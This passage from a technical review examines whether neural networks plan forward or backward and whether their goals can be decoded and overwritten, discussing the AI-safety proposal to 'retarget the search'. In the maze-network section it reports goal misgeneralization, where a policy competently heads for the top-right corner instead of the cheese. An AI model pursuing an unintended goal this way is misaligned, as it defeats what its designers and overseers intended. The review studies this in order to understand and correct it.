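A planner can also calculate *h*(*s*, *g*) instead of learning it, by chaining backward from the goal once before the forward search. In the seven-node tree with target 5 and moves allowed in both directions, the backward pass assigns distance 0 to node 5, 1 to node 2, 2 to nodes 1 and 4, 3 to node 3, and 4 to nodes 6 and 7. The forward search then goes straight from 1 to 2 to 5. Classical planners often work like this. Pattern databases, for example, are tables of distances built by searching backward from the goal in a simplified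 version of the problem. The "fast forward" heuristic, one of the heuristics Agostinelli and colleagues used with Fast Downward, expands a simplified problem forward from the current state and then traces a solution back from the goal. One planner can therefore use both directions, and someone who recorded only the order in which it explored states would call it a forward planner.

### Moving toward states that resemble the goal

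In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, an agent receives a goal along with each observation and learns to act on both. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied a version in which the agent gets no reward and practises with a single goal. It learns to represent each state *s* as a list of numbers, ψ(*s*), scaled to length 1. It also learns a representation φ(*s*, *a*) of each action *a* in each state, trained to resemble the states that tend to follow. The agent favours actions with a high value of

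φ(*s*, *a*) · ψ(*g*)

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The goal enters this formula only through ψ(*g*), so ψ(*g*) plays the part of the goal input in *h*(*s*, *g*).

Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, if training makes φ(*s*, *a*) match the average representation of the states that follow, the agent acts as though it earned a reward of ψ(*s*) · ψ(*g*) in each state it visits. This reward is 1 for a state that looks exactly like the goal, 0 for one that has nothing in common with it, and −1 for its opposite. At first, all states look similar, so they all resemble the goal. As the agent visits places without finding the goal, training pushes their similarity to the goal toward 0, which makes unvisited places more attractive. Once the agent finds the goal, similarity rises along the successful route.

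The agent chooses one action at a time without working out a full plan. In a simplified version, however, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced φ with the true rules of the environment, so the agent looks up the state each action would lead to and compares that state with the goal. This is one-step forward expansion with a heuristic that depends on the goal.

They tested their account by changing the representations directly. In a four-room maze, they gave a patch of the top-right room the same representation as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often, and it frequently detoured through the patch even on runs when it reached the real goal. They also moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal at several points in training. The agent headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself.

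Another experiment assigned every state in one room the representation −ψ(*g*), the negative of the goal's representation. The agent avoided that room during training and in later tests, and found other routes to the goal, without anyone having to design a penalty for entering the room. The Sokoban network has no input that allows this kind of control.

These edits change which places resemble the goal but leave ψ(*g*) unchanged. They are strong evidence that similarity to ψ(*g*) drives the agent, but they don't directly test whether replacing ψ(*g*) with a different vector would produce competent behaviour. The formula predicts that it would wherever the representations are accurate, and Bastankhah and colleagues report that the agent can reach a range of goals with a modified way of choosing actions. In one experiment, they also gave the agent a random vector that matched no real state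 as its goal. The agent explored room after room, and the states it had visited lost their resemblance to the vector. An inserted vector can therefore drive behaviour even when it doesn't correspond to any place the agent could reach.

### A target that matters only at the end

A model can also be given a target that doesn't affect its plan. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied transformers whose prompt lists a graph's edges, a target and a starting node. The transformer writes out a depth-first search one node at a time, including the steps back from dead ends. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn this search if its first layer is set by hand and training adjusts only the attention in the second.

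The network gives its highest score to children it hasn't visited and a lower one to the node it came from, so it turns back only when no unvisited children remain. The target affects neither score, because its token gets zero attention whatever weights the second layer learns. Only the rule that ends the search depends on the target. Using the target wouldn't help in training anyway, because in every training example it is an isolated node that the search can't reach. The trained search still works on graphs that weren't in the training data. In simulations with 16-node graphs, the network eventually chose a correct move in all 64,325 test situations.

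The hidden-tree transformer of Yang and colleagues also did not use its goal, but it had no information about the goal. Here a probe could decode the target perfectly from the prompt, but replacing the target inside the network would change none of the moves.

Deeper transformers can make use of the target. Ma and Sojoudi show how to build one with *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, that checks before each move whether the target is within

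*L* = 1 + 2<sup>*k*−3</sup>

steps. Three layers can look 2 steps ahead, and six layers can look 9 steps ahead. The first layer copies the target to every position. The second works out, for both ends of every edge, which nodes are reachable in one step. Each layer after that doubles the distance by joining these sets. For example, if *a* is within two steps of *u*, and *z* is within two steps of *a*, then *z* is within four steps of *u*. The last layer checks whether the target is in the set belonging to any unvisited child of the current node.

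In the seven-node tree, a three-layer version at node 1 would have the set {2, 4, 5} for node 2 and {3, 6, 7} for node 3. With target 6, it would move to node 3. The sets do not depend on the target, so if a researcher changed the copied target at the current position to 5 just before the last layer, the network would move to node 2 instead. This network uses the target only after its forward computation is finished, whereas the backward chain of Brinkmann and colleagues can't begin without the target.

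The researcher would again have to repeat the change at every step. The network would also keep searching after it reached node 5 unless the researcher changed the stopping rule, which would still end the search only at node 6.

The target influences moves only when it is within range. When it is farther away, the network uses ordinary depth-first search, and replacing one distant target with another has no effect until the search comes near one of them. The network also checks only whether a move can lead to the target within range, not how many steps it would take. Suppose edges lead from *u* to *v*, from *u* to the target, and from *v* to the target. A network that looks two steps ahead could go from *u* to *v*, even though the target is one step from *u*, because both moves pass the check.

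No one trained this look-ahead design. In their review of earlier research, Ma and Sojoudi say that training can produce it, but their theorem about learning covers only the two-layer search, which ignores the target. They also cite experiments by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers learned to keep a set of reachable nodes for each node, with the sets growing exponentially from layer to layer, so something similar may well emerge in practice.

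### The proposal to retarget the search

Retargeting the search is a proposal in AI safety to make a trained network safe by finding its goal and replacing it with a better one. Researchers would still have to decide what the new goal should be.

The proposal depends on two assumptions. The first is that the network's concepts include something close to what its designers want, such as the user's intentions, so that researchers can express the new goal in terms the network already uses. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search that can take a wide range of goals as input and return a plan for the one it is given.

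Supporters of the proposal give two reasons to expect such a search. First, training tends to favour compact solutions, and one search that handles many goals takes up less of a network than a separate procedure for each. Second, searching is easier when a planner can break a problem into parts. To get from node 4 to node 6 in the tree, it can first find a path from 4 to 1 and then one from 1 to 6. A planner that uses the same search for each part must be able to give it different goals. Researchers would then replace only the overall goal and let the network keep choosing its own subgoals.

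Sceptics doubt that training would keep the search general. If a network has only one overall goal, shortcuts that suit that goal make it more efficient, so training would probably build them in. A planner might consider ten plans and choose the best, but most of the work may go into generating those ten. If they all serve the old goal, changing the rule for choosing among them achieves little.

The point about subgoals is a partial answer, because a search that serves many subgoals can't specialise completely in one goal. But if one part of the network chooses goals and another searches for ways to achieve them, the part that chooses may be the one that matters for safety. Researchers would then have to find that part and override it without disabling the system.

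Supporters also point out that a person can take on almost any job and work out how to do it, which suggests that human brains contain a search of this kind. But sceptics expect that it would be hard to redirect a person to an arbitrary goal, even with complete access to their brain.

### A new goal test with an old heuristic

The chess engine Stockfish illustrates another objection. Its search could in principle look for anything, such as a position with as many pawns as possible. But its speed comes from heuristics that estimate whether a move helps to win, and these would be little help in collecting pawns. Its endgame tables would be useless too. Until someone developed new heuristics, which could take as much learning as the originals did, the engine would be far weaker at its new task than at chess.

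The seven-node tree illustrates the problem on a small scale. Suppose the planner uses best-first search, which always examines the discovered node with the lowest heuristic value and takes the lower-numbered node in a tie. It uses the fixed-goal planner's heuristic for target 6, which gives nodes 1 to 7 the values 2, 3, 1, 4, 4, 0 and 2. A researcher changes the goal test to node 5 but leaves the heuristic alone.

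The planner examines node 1 and discovers nodes 2 and 3, with values of 3 and 1. It examines node 3 and discovers nodes 6 and 7. Node 6 has a value of 0, so it comes next, but it now fails the test. Node 7, with a value of 2, fails too. The planner then examines node 2 and discovers nodes 4 and 5, both with a value of 4. It examines node 4 first, then reaches node 5.

| Goal test | Heuristic | Order of search | Nodes examined |
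|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | for 6 | 1, 3, 6 | 3 |
| 5 | for 5 | 1, 2, 5 | 3 |
| 5 | for 6 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 2, 4, 5 | 7 |
| 6 | for 5 | 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, 6 | 6 |

With the old heuristic, the planner examines every node in the tree. A depth-first search that chose its branches at random would examine five on average, so the old heuristic is worse than none here. The gap grows quickly with the size of the tree. In a tree of the same shape with ten levels below the root, a planner with the right heuristic examines 11 of the 2,047 nodes before it finds its new target, while one whose heuristic still points to a leaf in the other half examines at least 1,536.

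The goal test decides where an unlimited search ends, as the last two rows of the table show, but the heuristic can decide where a planner with limited time goes. If the planner with a test for 5 and a heuristic for 6 could examine only three nodes before moving toward the best one it had found, it would examine 1, 3 and 6 and then head for node 6. A researcher who had found the goal test and correctly changed it from 6 to 5 would therefore see the planner head efficiently for its old goal.

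Supporters of retargeting reply that a planner can generate heuristics for new goals as it needs them. The standard method is relaxation, which drops some of a problem's constraints and uses the cost of solving the easier version as an estimate. In a maze on a grid, for instance, a planner could ignore the walls. The distance from state *s* to goal *g* is then

*h*(*s*, *g*) = |*x*<sub>*s*</sub> − *x*<sub>*g*</sub>| + |*y*<sub>*s*</sub> − *y*<sub>*g*</sub>|

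Adding the horizontal and vertical distances from the square (2, 3) to a goal at (5, 7) gives 3 + 4 = 7 steps. If the goal moves to (2, 4), the same formula gives 1. This heuristic assumes movement on a grid, but it works for any goal there. Supporters expect many heuristics to be like this, because constraints such as limited time and money affect nearly everything a planner might want to do. A planner that generates its heuristic from the goal would need only one goal variable, and changing it would update both the search and the test.

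Some supporters also accept that a retargeted system would be less efficient than before, but argue that it could still be good enough. That depends on the competition, because a safe system that plans much more slowly may lose out if other developers don't retarget their systems.

The learned systems give each side some support. The heuristic of Agostinelli and colleagues handles nearly any goal in its puzzle, so training on varied goals can produce the general heuristics that supporters expect. The networks of Wang and colleagues also trained on many targets, but they learned a separate row for each and couldn't infer missing entries. Leela always played to win, and its policy has no known input for any other goal.

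The systems that accept new goals were trained on varied targets. Retargeting as a safety measure would have to change the network's overall objective, which training usually holds constant. The sceptics have the stronger case here, because a network can perform just as well in training with heuristics that serve only that objective. Retargeting is most likely to work if the network pursues its overall objective with the same search it uses for subgoals, because the objective would then be supplied through an input that training varied. The Sokoban networks have some of this flexibility, since they plan routes to boxes as well as to targets, but it doesn't seem to extend to their rule that boxes belong on targets.

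## How to test a network's planning direction and its goal

Researchers can use the direction of planning as a clue to a network's goal only if they can establish that direction, which is easy to misread. They also need to test for the goal separately.

### Output order and computation order

A network can compute its answer in one order and write it in the opposite order. Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer writes paths from the root down, but it works out short paths from the target up. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* studies the same task in a one-layer transformer, which is too shallow to climb the tree in a single pass, so it writes out the climb. For target 6 in the seven-node tree, it first writes the path from 6 to 3 to 1, then reverses it to give the answer 1, 3, 6. One attention head finds the next node, while another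 tracks the stage and switches the network from climbing to descending when the path reaches the root.

The climb works by matching. The network receives each edge as a pair of parent and child, and an attention head compares the current node with the child in every pair. In the weights that the paper constructs, a match scores α and everything else scores 0. At the first step in the seven-node tree, the head chooses among eight entries (six edges, the root and the target), so the edge 3→6 receives this share of its attention:

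*e*<sup>α</sup> / (*e*<sup>α</sup> + 7)

The share is 0.51 if α is 2 and 0.9997 if α is 10. The paper proves that training produces weights of this form.

Someone who saw only the final 1, 3, 6 would call this network a forward planner. The full output reveals the direction only because the network has to use what it writes. Large language models, by contrast, can write explanations that don't match their computation. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, how it had added 36 and 59, it answered that it had added the ones and carried the 1. But one set of its activations had computed the rough size of the sum, another had computed the last digit, and the model had combined the two.

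### Searching from every node at once

Some networks don't plan in a single direction. Saparov and colleagues (*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, 2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. Each input listed the edges, a start node and a target node, and the network had to output the next node on a path from the start to the target. The trained networks seem to search from every node in parallel, merging sets of reachable nodes much like Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead design.

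If *a* can reach *c* and *c* can reach *e*, a merge adds *e* to the set of nodes reachable from *a*. This extends a search forward from *a*, but it also connects *e* to a node further back. Saparov and colleagues point out that a network could equally store, for each node, the nodes that lead to it.

To find this algorithm, they changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the output. For each weight that mattered, they altered node labels and positions in the input to see what information it depended on. They repeated this for 2,000 inputs and checked whether an unbroken series of merges linked every node on the path to the output. It did for almost all inputs in the trained networks, but not in a network with random weights. They acknowledge that the networks may also use other methods on some inputs.

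Like Ma and Sojoudi's design, the merging algorithm doesn't need the target until the last step. The trained networks may use the target earlier, because the analysis also accepted operations that copy information from nodes reachable from the start or the target.

Test problems also need to be long enough to tell forward and backward search apart, because on short problems the two pass through nearly the same states. In the random graphs that Saparov and colleagues generated without special care, the network usually had to search only one or two steps ahead.

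### Evidence that would settle the direction

In a larger tree numbered like the seven-node one, the children of node *n* are 2*n* and 2*n* + 1, so the path from the root to node 24 is 1, 3, 6, 12, 24. In a network that chains backward, node 12 should become decodable first, then 6, then 3. In a network that expands forward, nodes 2 and 3 should become decodable first and node 12 much later. A blind forward search should also leave traces of nodes off the path, such as 4 and 5, which a backward chain from node 24 never visits.

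The order in which probes succeed is only suggestive. Patching intermediate states gives stronger evidence. If researchers replace node 12 with node 8 partway through a backward chain, the network should compute node 4 next instead of node 6. If they replace node 3 with node 2 partway through a forward expansion, it should compute nodes 4 and 5 next instead of 6 and 7. Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing to test the order of a chain in a similar way.

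These tests have to track the intermediate states because the effect on the first move is ambiguous. It was ambiguous for the attention head in Leela that carries information "backward in time".

A simpler test changes only the target in the prompt and compares the network's intermediate states. These differ from the first step onward if the network chains backward from the target, but stay the same until the goal test if it searches forward blindly. A forward search guided by a heuristic for the target also makes different choices early, so researchers would still need to patch intermediate states to distinguish it from backward chaining.

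### Four tests for a goal

Researchers can test for a goal by decoding it, overwriting it, erasing it or transplanting it from another problem. To overwrite a goal, they write in a value they constructed, such as the direction a probe associates with node 4. To erase it, they can, for example, set the relevant activations to their average. To transplant it, they patch in activations from a real problem with a different target. The advantage of a transplant is that the network itself produced the activations, so they are in a format it can use.

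The table gives the expected results for each combination of direction and goal in the seven-node tree when the original target is node 6, assuming the edits change every copy of the target that the network uses.

| | Decode | Overwrite with node 4 | Erase | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Backward, replaceable** | A probe finds 6 before the chain begins | The chain becomes 4, 2, 1 and the planner reaches node 4 | No chain forms | The planner chains back from the other problem's target |
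| **Backward, fixed** | The chain always begins at 6, so a probe has no variation to learn from | The plan stays the same or breaks | The chain breaks, unless the weights supply 6 again | The target stays 6, because every problem has that target |
| **Forward, replaceable** | A probe finds 6 by the time the planner compares it with other nodes | The planner reaches node 4, perhaps after exploring the same nodes as before | The planner explores but cannot recognize its target | The planner stops at the other problem's target |
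| **Forward, fixed** | A probe finds scores for nodes but no separate target | There is no target to overwrite, and new scores change only the moves that use them | Without its scores, the planner chooses badly | The target stays 6, and scores from another layout may cause errors |

The tests distinguish replaceable goals from fixed ones, but they do little to distinguish forward from backward planning. After a successful overwrite, forward and backward planners with replaceable goals both end up at node 4. One difference is that a late edit can still redirect a forward planner that uses its target only in the goal test.

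A transplant needs a control in which the activations come from a different problem with the same target. This control should leave the planner's destination unchanged. Scoring only the first move left the patching experiments on trees inconclusive, so researchers should score the whole route.

### Decoding a goal in a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, relied mainly on decoding. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, a text grid with symbols for the walls, the agent and the goal, and had it choose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares.

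Each probe received the coordinates of one square and the model's activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began its written reasoning. The probe predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network used as a probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on those grids.

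The better probe recovered between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also marked neighbouring squares as the goal. Arghal and colleagues found that its single best guess was on average less than two squares from the goal, even on the largest grids. The model therefore still carries approximate information about the goal's position at the end of the prompt. This information isn't very explicit by Kirsh's standard, though, because a linear readout can't recover the map well.

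Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's moves with the decoded maps and found that, on average, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map. Among moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded one. They interpret this as a sign that many mistakes come from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But with only four possible moves, some of these matches would occur by chance. The moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the decoded map.

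Arghal and colleagues also ran an intervention, which they describe as preliminary. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. They patched activations from one grid into the other, either at the tokens for the grid or around the model's written reasoning. Patching a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Patching all the layers at once did change it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 cases.

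The all-layer patches are weak evidence for a replaceable goal. Replacing the activations at every layer of the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and doing so just before the answer is close to copying in a different answer. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers. They show that the goal's position can be decoded, but not that any decoded variable drives the planning.

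They also trained decoders to predict the model's next ten moves. The best one predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model's written reasoning and 41.5% before it. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The drop from 41.5% to 7.3% doesn't show that the model plans forward, because a five-move prediction counts as correct only if every move is right.

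### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) got further by editing the target. They studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five square in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal other than the intended one.

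Mini and colleagues looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. They identified 11 by eye in which the activations marked the cheese's position. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the activations of all 11 with those from other mazes. They then checked the most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The gap shows that the channels influence the route mainly through the cheese's position, and the 11% suggests they also carry something else.

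One edit set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value. In many mazes, the mouse then ignored the real cheese and headed for the place the edit marked. The edit didn't work everywhere, and it worked less well the farther the marked place was from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure how well these edits worked, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, marked each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the network's probabilities of taking each correct step toward it. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, the network would walk straight to a square ten steps away about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time. This is a strict test, because one step back counts as failure, but the low rates show why Mini and colleagues claim only partial control. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit,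 so the network probably has other circuits that track it.

These channels come close to an explicit target, because they carry the target's position and editing them changes the mouse's destination. They don't carry the standing objective, which is the rule that makes cheese worth pursuing, and no edit to them would make the mouse seek something else that the image shows. Some readers have questioned whether the channels represent a goal at all, since they may instead represent the network's information about where the cheese is. An edit would then mislead the mouse about the cheese's location without changing what it seeks. Distinguishing the target from the standing objective resolves part of this dispute.

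The study doesn't establish which direction the network plans in. The network could trace routes back from the cheese, expand forward from the mouse, or use visual cues without searching. There is some evidence for visual cues, since the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the mouse went there, even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. Planning based only on route length would ignore straight-line distance, because walls can make the route to nearby cheese long. A network whose target can be partly replaced may therefore still barely plan.

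### Replacing a planned rhyme

The strongest evidence that a language model has a replaceable target comes from poetry. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that each tend to correspond to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

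When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The change affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. The researchers also inserted features for "green" or "rabbit" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a line about rain, for example, the model described the world as "wet and green". Editing the same features at other positions had no effect.

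This comes close to a complete test of replacement, because the model wrote a sensible line that led to the new word. In many of these poems, the new line no longer rhymed, so the model was writing toward a target that its usual rhyming rule would have excluded. The edit therefore replaced the target but not the standing objective of rhyming. The evidence comes from one proprietary model, though, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

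Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What’s the Plan?*, repeated the experiment with a simpler method on 23 open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged the model's activations over lines ending in each rhyme and added the scaled difference to one token near the end of the first line:

*s* = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

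In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the original one had without the edit. The weakest rhymers did worse.

To check whether the models wrote toward the new rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the last words of the second lines and had the same model complete them without the first line. If the earlier words lead naturally to the planned rhyme, the model should still choose that rhyme more often than chance. It did, at nearly the same rate for edited lines as for unedited ones. In a separate test with questions, steering a model toward an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" also made it write "a" instead of "an" before the noun.

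In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads account for most of the effect of editing the end of the first line. They attend to the end of that line from every position in the second, so one edit can influence the whole second line. Replacing only the output of these two heads recovered 59% to 93% of the edit's effect in four examples.

Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by editing the representation of the first line's last word, but this may not reveal a plan. Turning "sick" into "pain" might simply change which word the model has to rhyme with. Editing the line break is a better test of a plan, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Similarly, Ma and Rui (2026) found in *Where's the Plan?* that probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families they tested, but patching showed that only Gemma3 27B relied on that information.

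*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning within a single pass only if it has a representation that helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next. When completing couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Steering models toward a planned word can make them plan more, especially larger models. Successfully overwriting a model's target may therefore show that the model can use a target without showing that it normally sets one.

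The terms in this research can also confuse readers about direction. Maar and colleagues use "forward planning" for representing the rhyme in advance, and "backward planning" for using that representation to choose the words before the rhyme. Neither term describes the order of a search. The Haiku study likewise describes the model as reasoning backward from the planned word, but its experiments show only that the planned word influences the earlier ones. A model that writes forward and favours words likely to lead to "rabbit" would give the same results. No one has shown that Haiku works out the second-to-last word first and then the one before it.

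### Devaluation tests

Psychologists have long used devaluation tests to look for goals they cannot edit. They change the value of an outcome and watch whether the animal's behaviour changes too. Abel and Ho, citing Dickinson (1985), give the example of a rat that has learned to find water in a maze. The experimenters move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little retraining, psychologists take this as evidence that it represents a goal. If it keeps going there, they attribute its route to habit.

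The amount of retraining matters because a rat acting out of habit will also change its behavior if it has enough time to learn a new habit, while a rat pursuing a goal can adjust sooner. For a network with fixed weights, the equivalent test would be to supply the new information in the input or the activations and see whether the plan changes at once.

Arghal and colleagues' experiments with keys come close to such a test. In one set of grids, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its pursuit of the key thus depended mostly on whether the key was useful, but partly on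 something like a habit.

The maze network also shows some habit when it goes to the top-right corner even though the cheese is elsewhere, much like a rat returning to where the water used to be. In about 71% of the mazes where it had to choose between the corner and the cheese, it went to the cheese. But a network could pass this test without a replaceable goal, by turning toward any cheese in view.

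Devaluation tests whether behaviour depends on an outcome's value, which makes it a more direct test of the standing objective than editing the target's position. It can't locate the variable responsible or reveal the direction of planning. For example, if node 6 lost its value, a planner that always chains backward from it and one that follows a fixed heuristic toward it would both keep going there.

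### What a failed overwrite can mean

A planner that keeps heading for its old target after an edit may have no goal variable. In the hidden-tree transformer of Yang and colleagues, for instance, no edit could specify a new goal, because only the environment detects the goal. But a network with an explicit target can produce the same result.

One possibility is that the network has another copy of the goal. In the maze network, circuits outside the 11 channels probably still carried the real position of the cheese. In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, the other layers could supply the old position after researchers patched one layer. Researchers can test for redundant copies by editing more places at once, but editing everything amounts to changing the input. The smallest set of edits that redirects the whole plan is more informative. Erasing a single copy gives equally ambiguous results,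 since the network can still use any others it has.

An edit may also fail because the network can't use it. The edit may be too weak, in the wrong place or too late, or it may produce a pattern that never occurs in normal use. Mini and colleagues had to tune the size of their edit, Maar and colleagues got more consistent results when they scaled theirs up by 1.5 or 2, and the edits to Haiku worked only at the line break. A probe can also find a pattern that accompanies the target but that the network doesn't use. If a transplant from a real problem succeeds where a constructed edit fails, the constructed edit probably had the wrong format. Some attempts to change the Sokoban network's next target with directions from a probe may have failed for this reason.

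An edit can also fail even when the network can read it, because another influence overrides it. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the same maze network, where many channels indicate which way to go. When the cheese was outside the region where it had been in training, these channels often pointed toward the top-right corner. An edit that correctly moves the target might therefore fail because a later part of the network steers toward the corner.

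Changing the target in the input helps narrow down these explanations. If the planner then goes to the new target, information about that target must pass through the activations somewhere, so a failed overwrite means that researchers edited the wrong place or used the wrong format. Researchers can't use this check for an objective that no input can change. To conclude that the network has no variable for such an objective, they would need to explain how it chooses its moves without one, as Yang and colleagues have for their two attention heads.

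## Which direction better predicts generalization to new goals

If researchers can establish which direction a network plans in, they might be able to predict how it will handle goals it wasn't trained on. The argument from Pre(*g*) suggests that a backward planner should generalize better, because it uses the same machinery for every goal. But a goal can be new in several ways, and a planner that handles one kind of new goal may fail on another.

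### Three kinds of new goal

The smallest change is a new target of a familiar kind. For example, a planner trained on targets 4, 5 and 6 in the seven-node tree might receive target 7. The relation between the start and the target can also be new. If node 6 had children 12 and 13, target 12 would be three edges from the root, farther than any target in training. The relation is also new when the start and target are both familiar but never appeared together in training. Finally, the standing objective can change, for instance from "reach the marked leaf" to "reach any leaf except the marked one".

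The table shows what each type of planner should do, judging only by how its algorithm works.

| | New target | Untrained relation | New standing objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backward chaining** | Chains from the new target with no new learning | Repeats the same step more often, until it runs out of layers or time | Keeps chaining from the marked node unless something supplies new starting points |
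| **Blind forward search** | Explores as before and stops at the new target | Explores for longer | Succeeds if someone changes the goal test |
| **Fixed heuristic** | Heads for the old target | Heads for the old target | Heads for the old target |
| **Goal-conditioned heuristic** | Succeeds if training covered similar targets | Depends on whether its estimates extend to the new pair | Fails unless the goal input can express the new objective |

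Backward chaining is limited by the length of the chain. The chain for target 12 is 12, 6, 3, 1, which needs three applications of Pre instead of two, so a network with enough layers for only two would stop at node 3. Within that limit, new and more distant targets require no new learning.

A new objective such as "any leaf except 6" is harder because the chain has to start from three leaves, 4, 5 and 7. Pre could process all three at once, but another part of the network would have to turn a mark on node 6 into those three leaves, and training never required the network to do that.

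Blind forward search copes surprisingly well with a new objective. In the hidden-tree task of Yang and colleagues, the environment could attach the goal label to every leaf but one, and the same network would still find a goal leaf. The planner that represents the least about its goal would therefore adapt most easily, but only because the environment's labels change and the planner doesn't have to.

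A goal-conditioned heuristic *h*(*s*, *g*) has no such guarantee. If training never adjusted its estimate for start 1 and target 12, the estimate depends on how well the network generalizes from similar pairs. ALPINE's failure on starts and targets that had not appeared together in training shows that this generalization can be poor.

### What each direction costs

Blind forward search can reach any target in the tree, but it may take a long time. If a tree has *N* leaves and each is equally likely to be the target, the search is equally likely to find it at the first leaf, the second, and so on. The average number of leaves it checks is

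(1 + 2 + … + *N*) / *N* = (*N* + 1) / 2

Forward search checks an average of 2.5 leaves in the seven-node tree. In a tree with ten levels below the root and 1,024 leaves, it checks an average of 512.5, while backward chaining needs ten steps. A network that has to choose its first move in a single pass through its layers can't do hundreds of checks in a row, but it could avoid them by merging sets of reachable nodes in parallel.

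Backward chaining has this advantage because of the tree's shape. Suppose every arrow in the seven-node tree points the other way, and the planner starts at node 6 with node 1 as its target. A forward planner now has only one move at each node, while a backward planner that starts from node 1 has to consider four leaves. If each state can be reached from three others, as the shop can be from home, work or a restaurant, a blind backward search could have to consider 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 states at a distance of ten steps. That number multiplies again if many states satisfy the goal.

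A backward planner may be able to pursue every new goal in principle but fail at most of them in practice. Which direction takes less computation depends on the environment and on where the goal lies in it, so we can't predict from direction alone how well a network with limited time will generalize.

### Path-star graphs and the order of the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan ran the best-known experiment on this question in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). They trained networks on path-star graphs, in which several arms of equal length extend from a central node. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then the centre and the target, which is the last node of one arm. The network must write out the path from the centre to the target.

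Only the first move requires a choice, because every later node has a single successor. A forward planner would have to follow each arm to its end to find the right one, while a backward planner could follow the only path from the target to the centre and then reverse it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the networks on 200,000 graphs by next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the network saw the correct preceding nodes whenever it predicted the next one. In other runs, they reversed the answer to run from the target to the centre. In a third, "teacherless" version, they kept the original order but replaced the correct nodes in the input with dummy tokens. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model, produced the exact path on new graphs.

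| Graph | Guessing an arm | Standard | Reversed | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes long | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes long | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes long | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes long | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes long | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Two smaller networks trained from scratch also did well with reversed answers, except on the graphs with 20 arms, where they failed in both orders.

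Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the standard failure to a shortcut. When the network predicts the third node of the path, the second is already in its input, so it only has to look up one edge. It soon predicts all the later nodes correctly this way, and can then learn to plan only from the first move. To confirm this, they gave the trained networks a randomly chosen first move. The networks followed that arm to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the target, except on the graphs with 20 arms.

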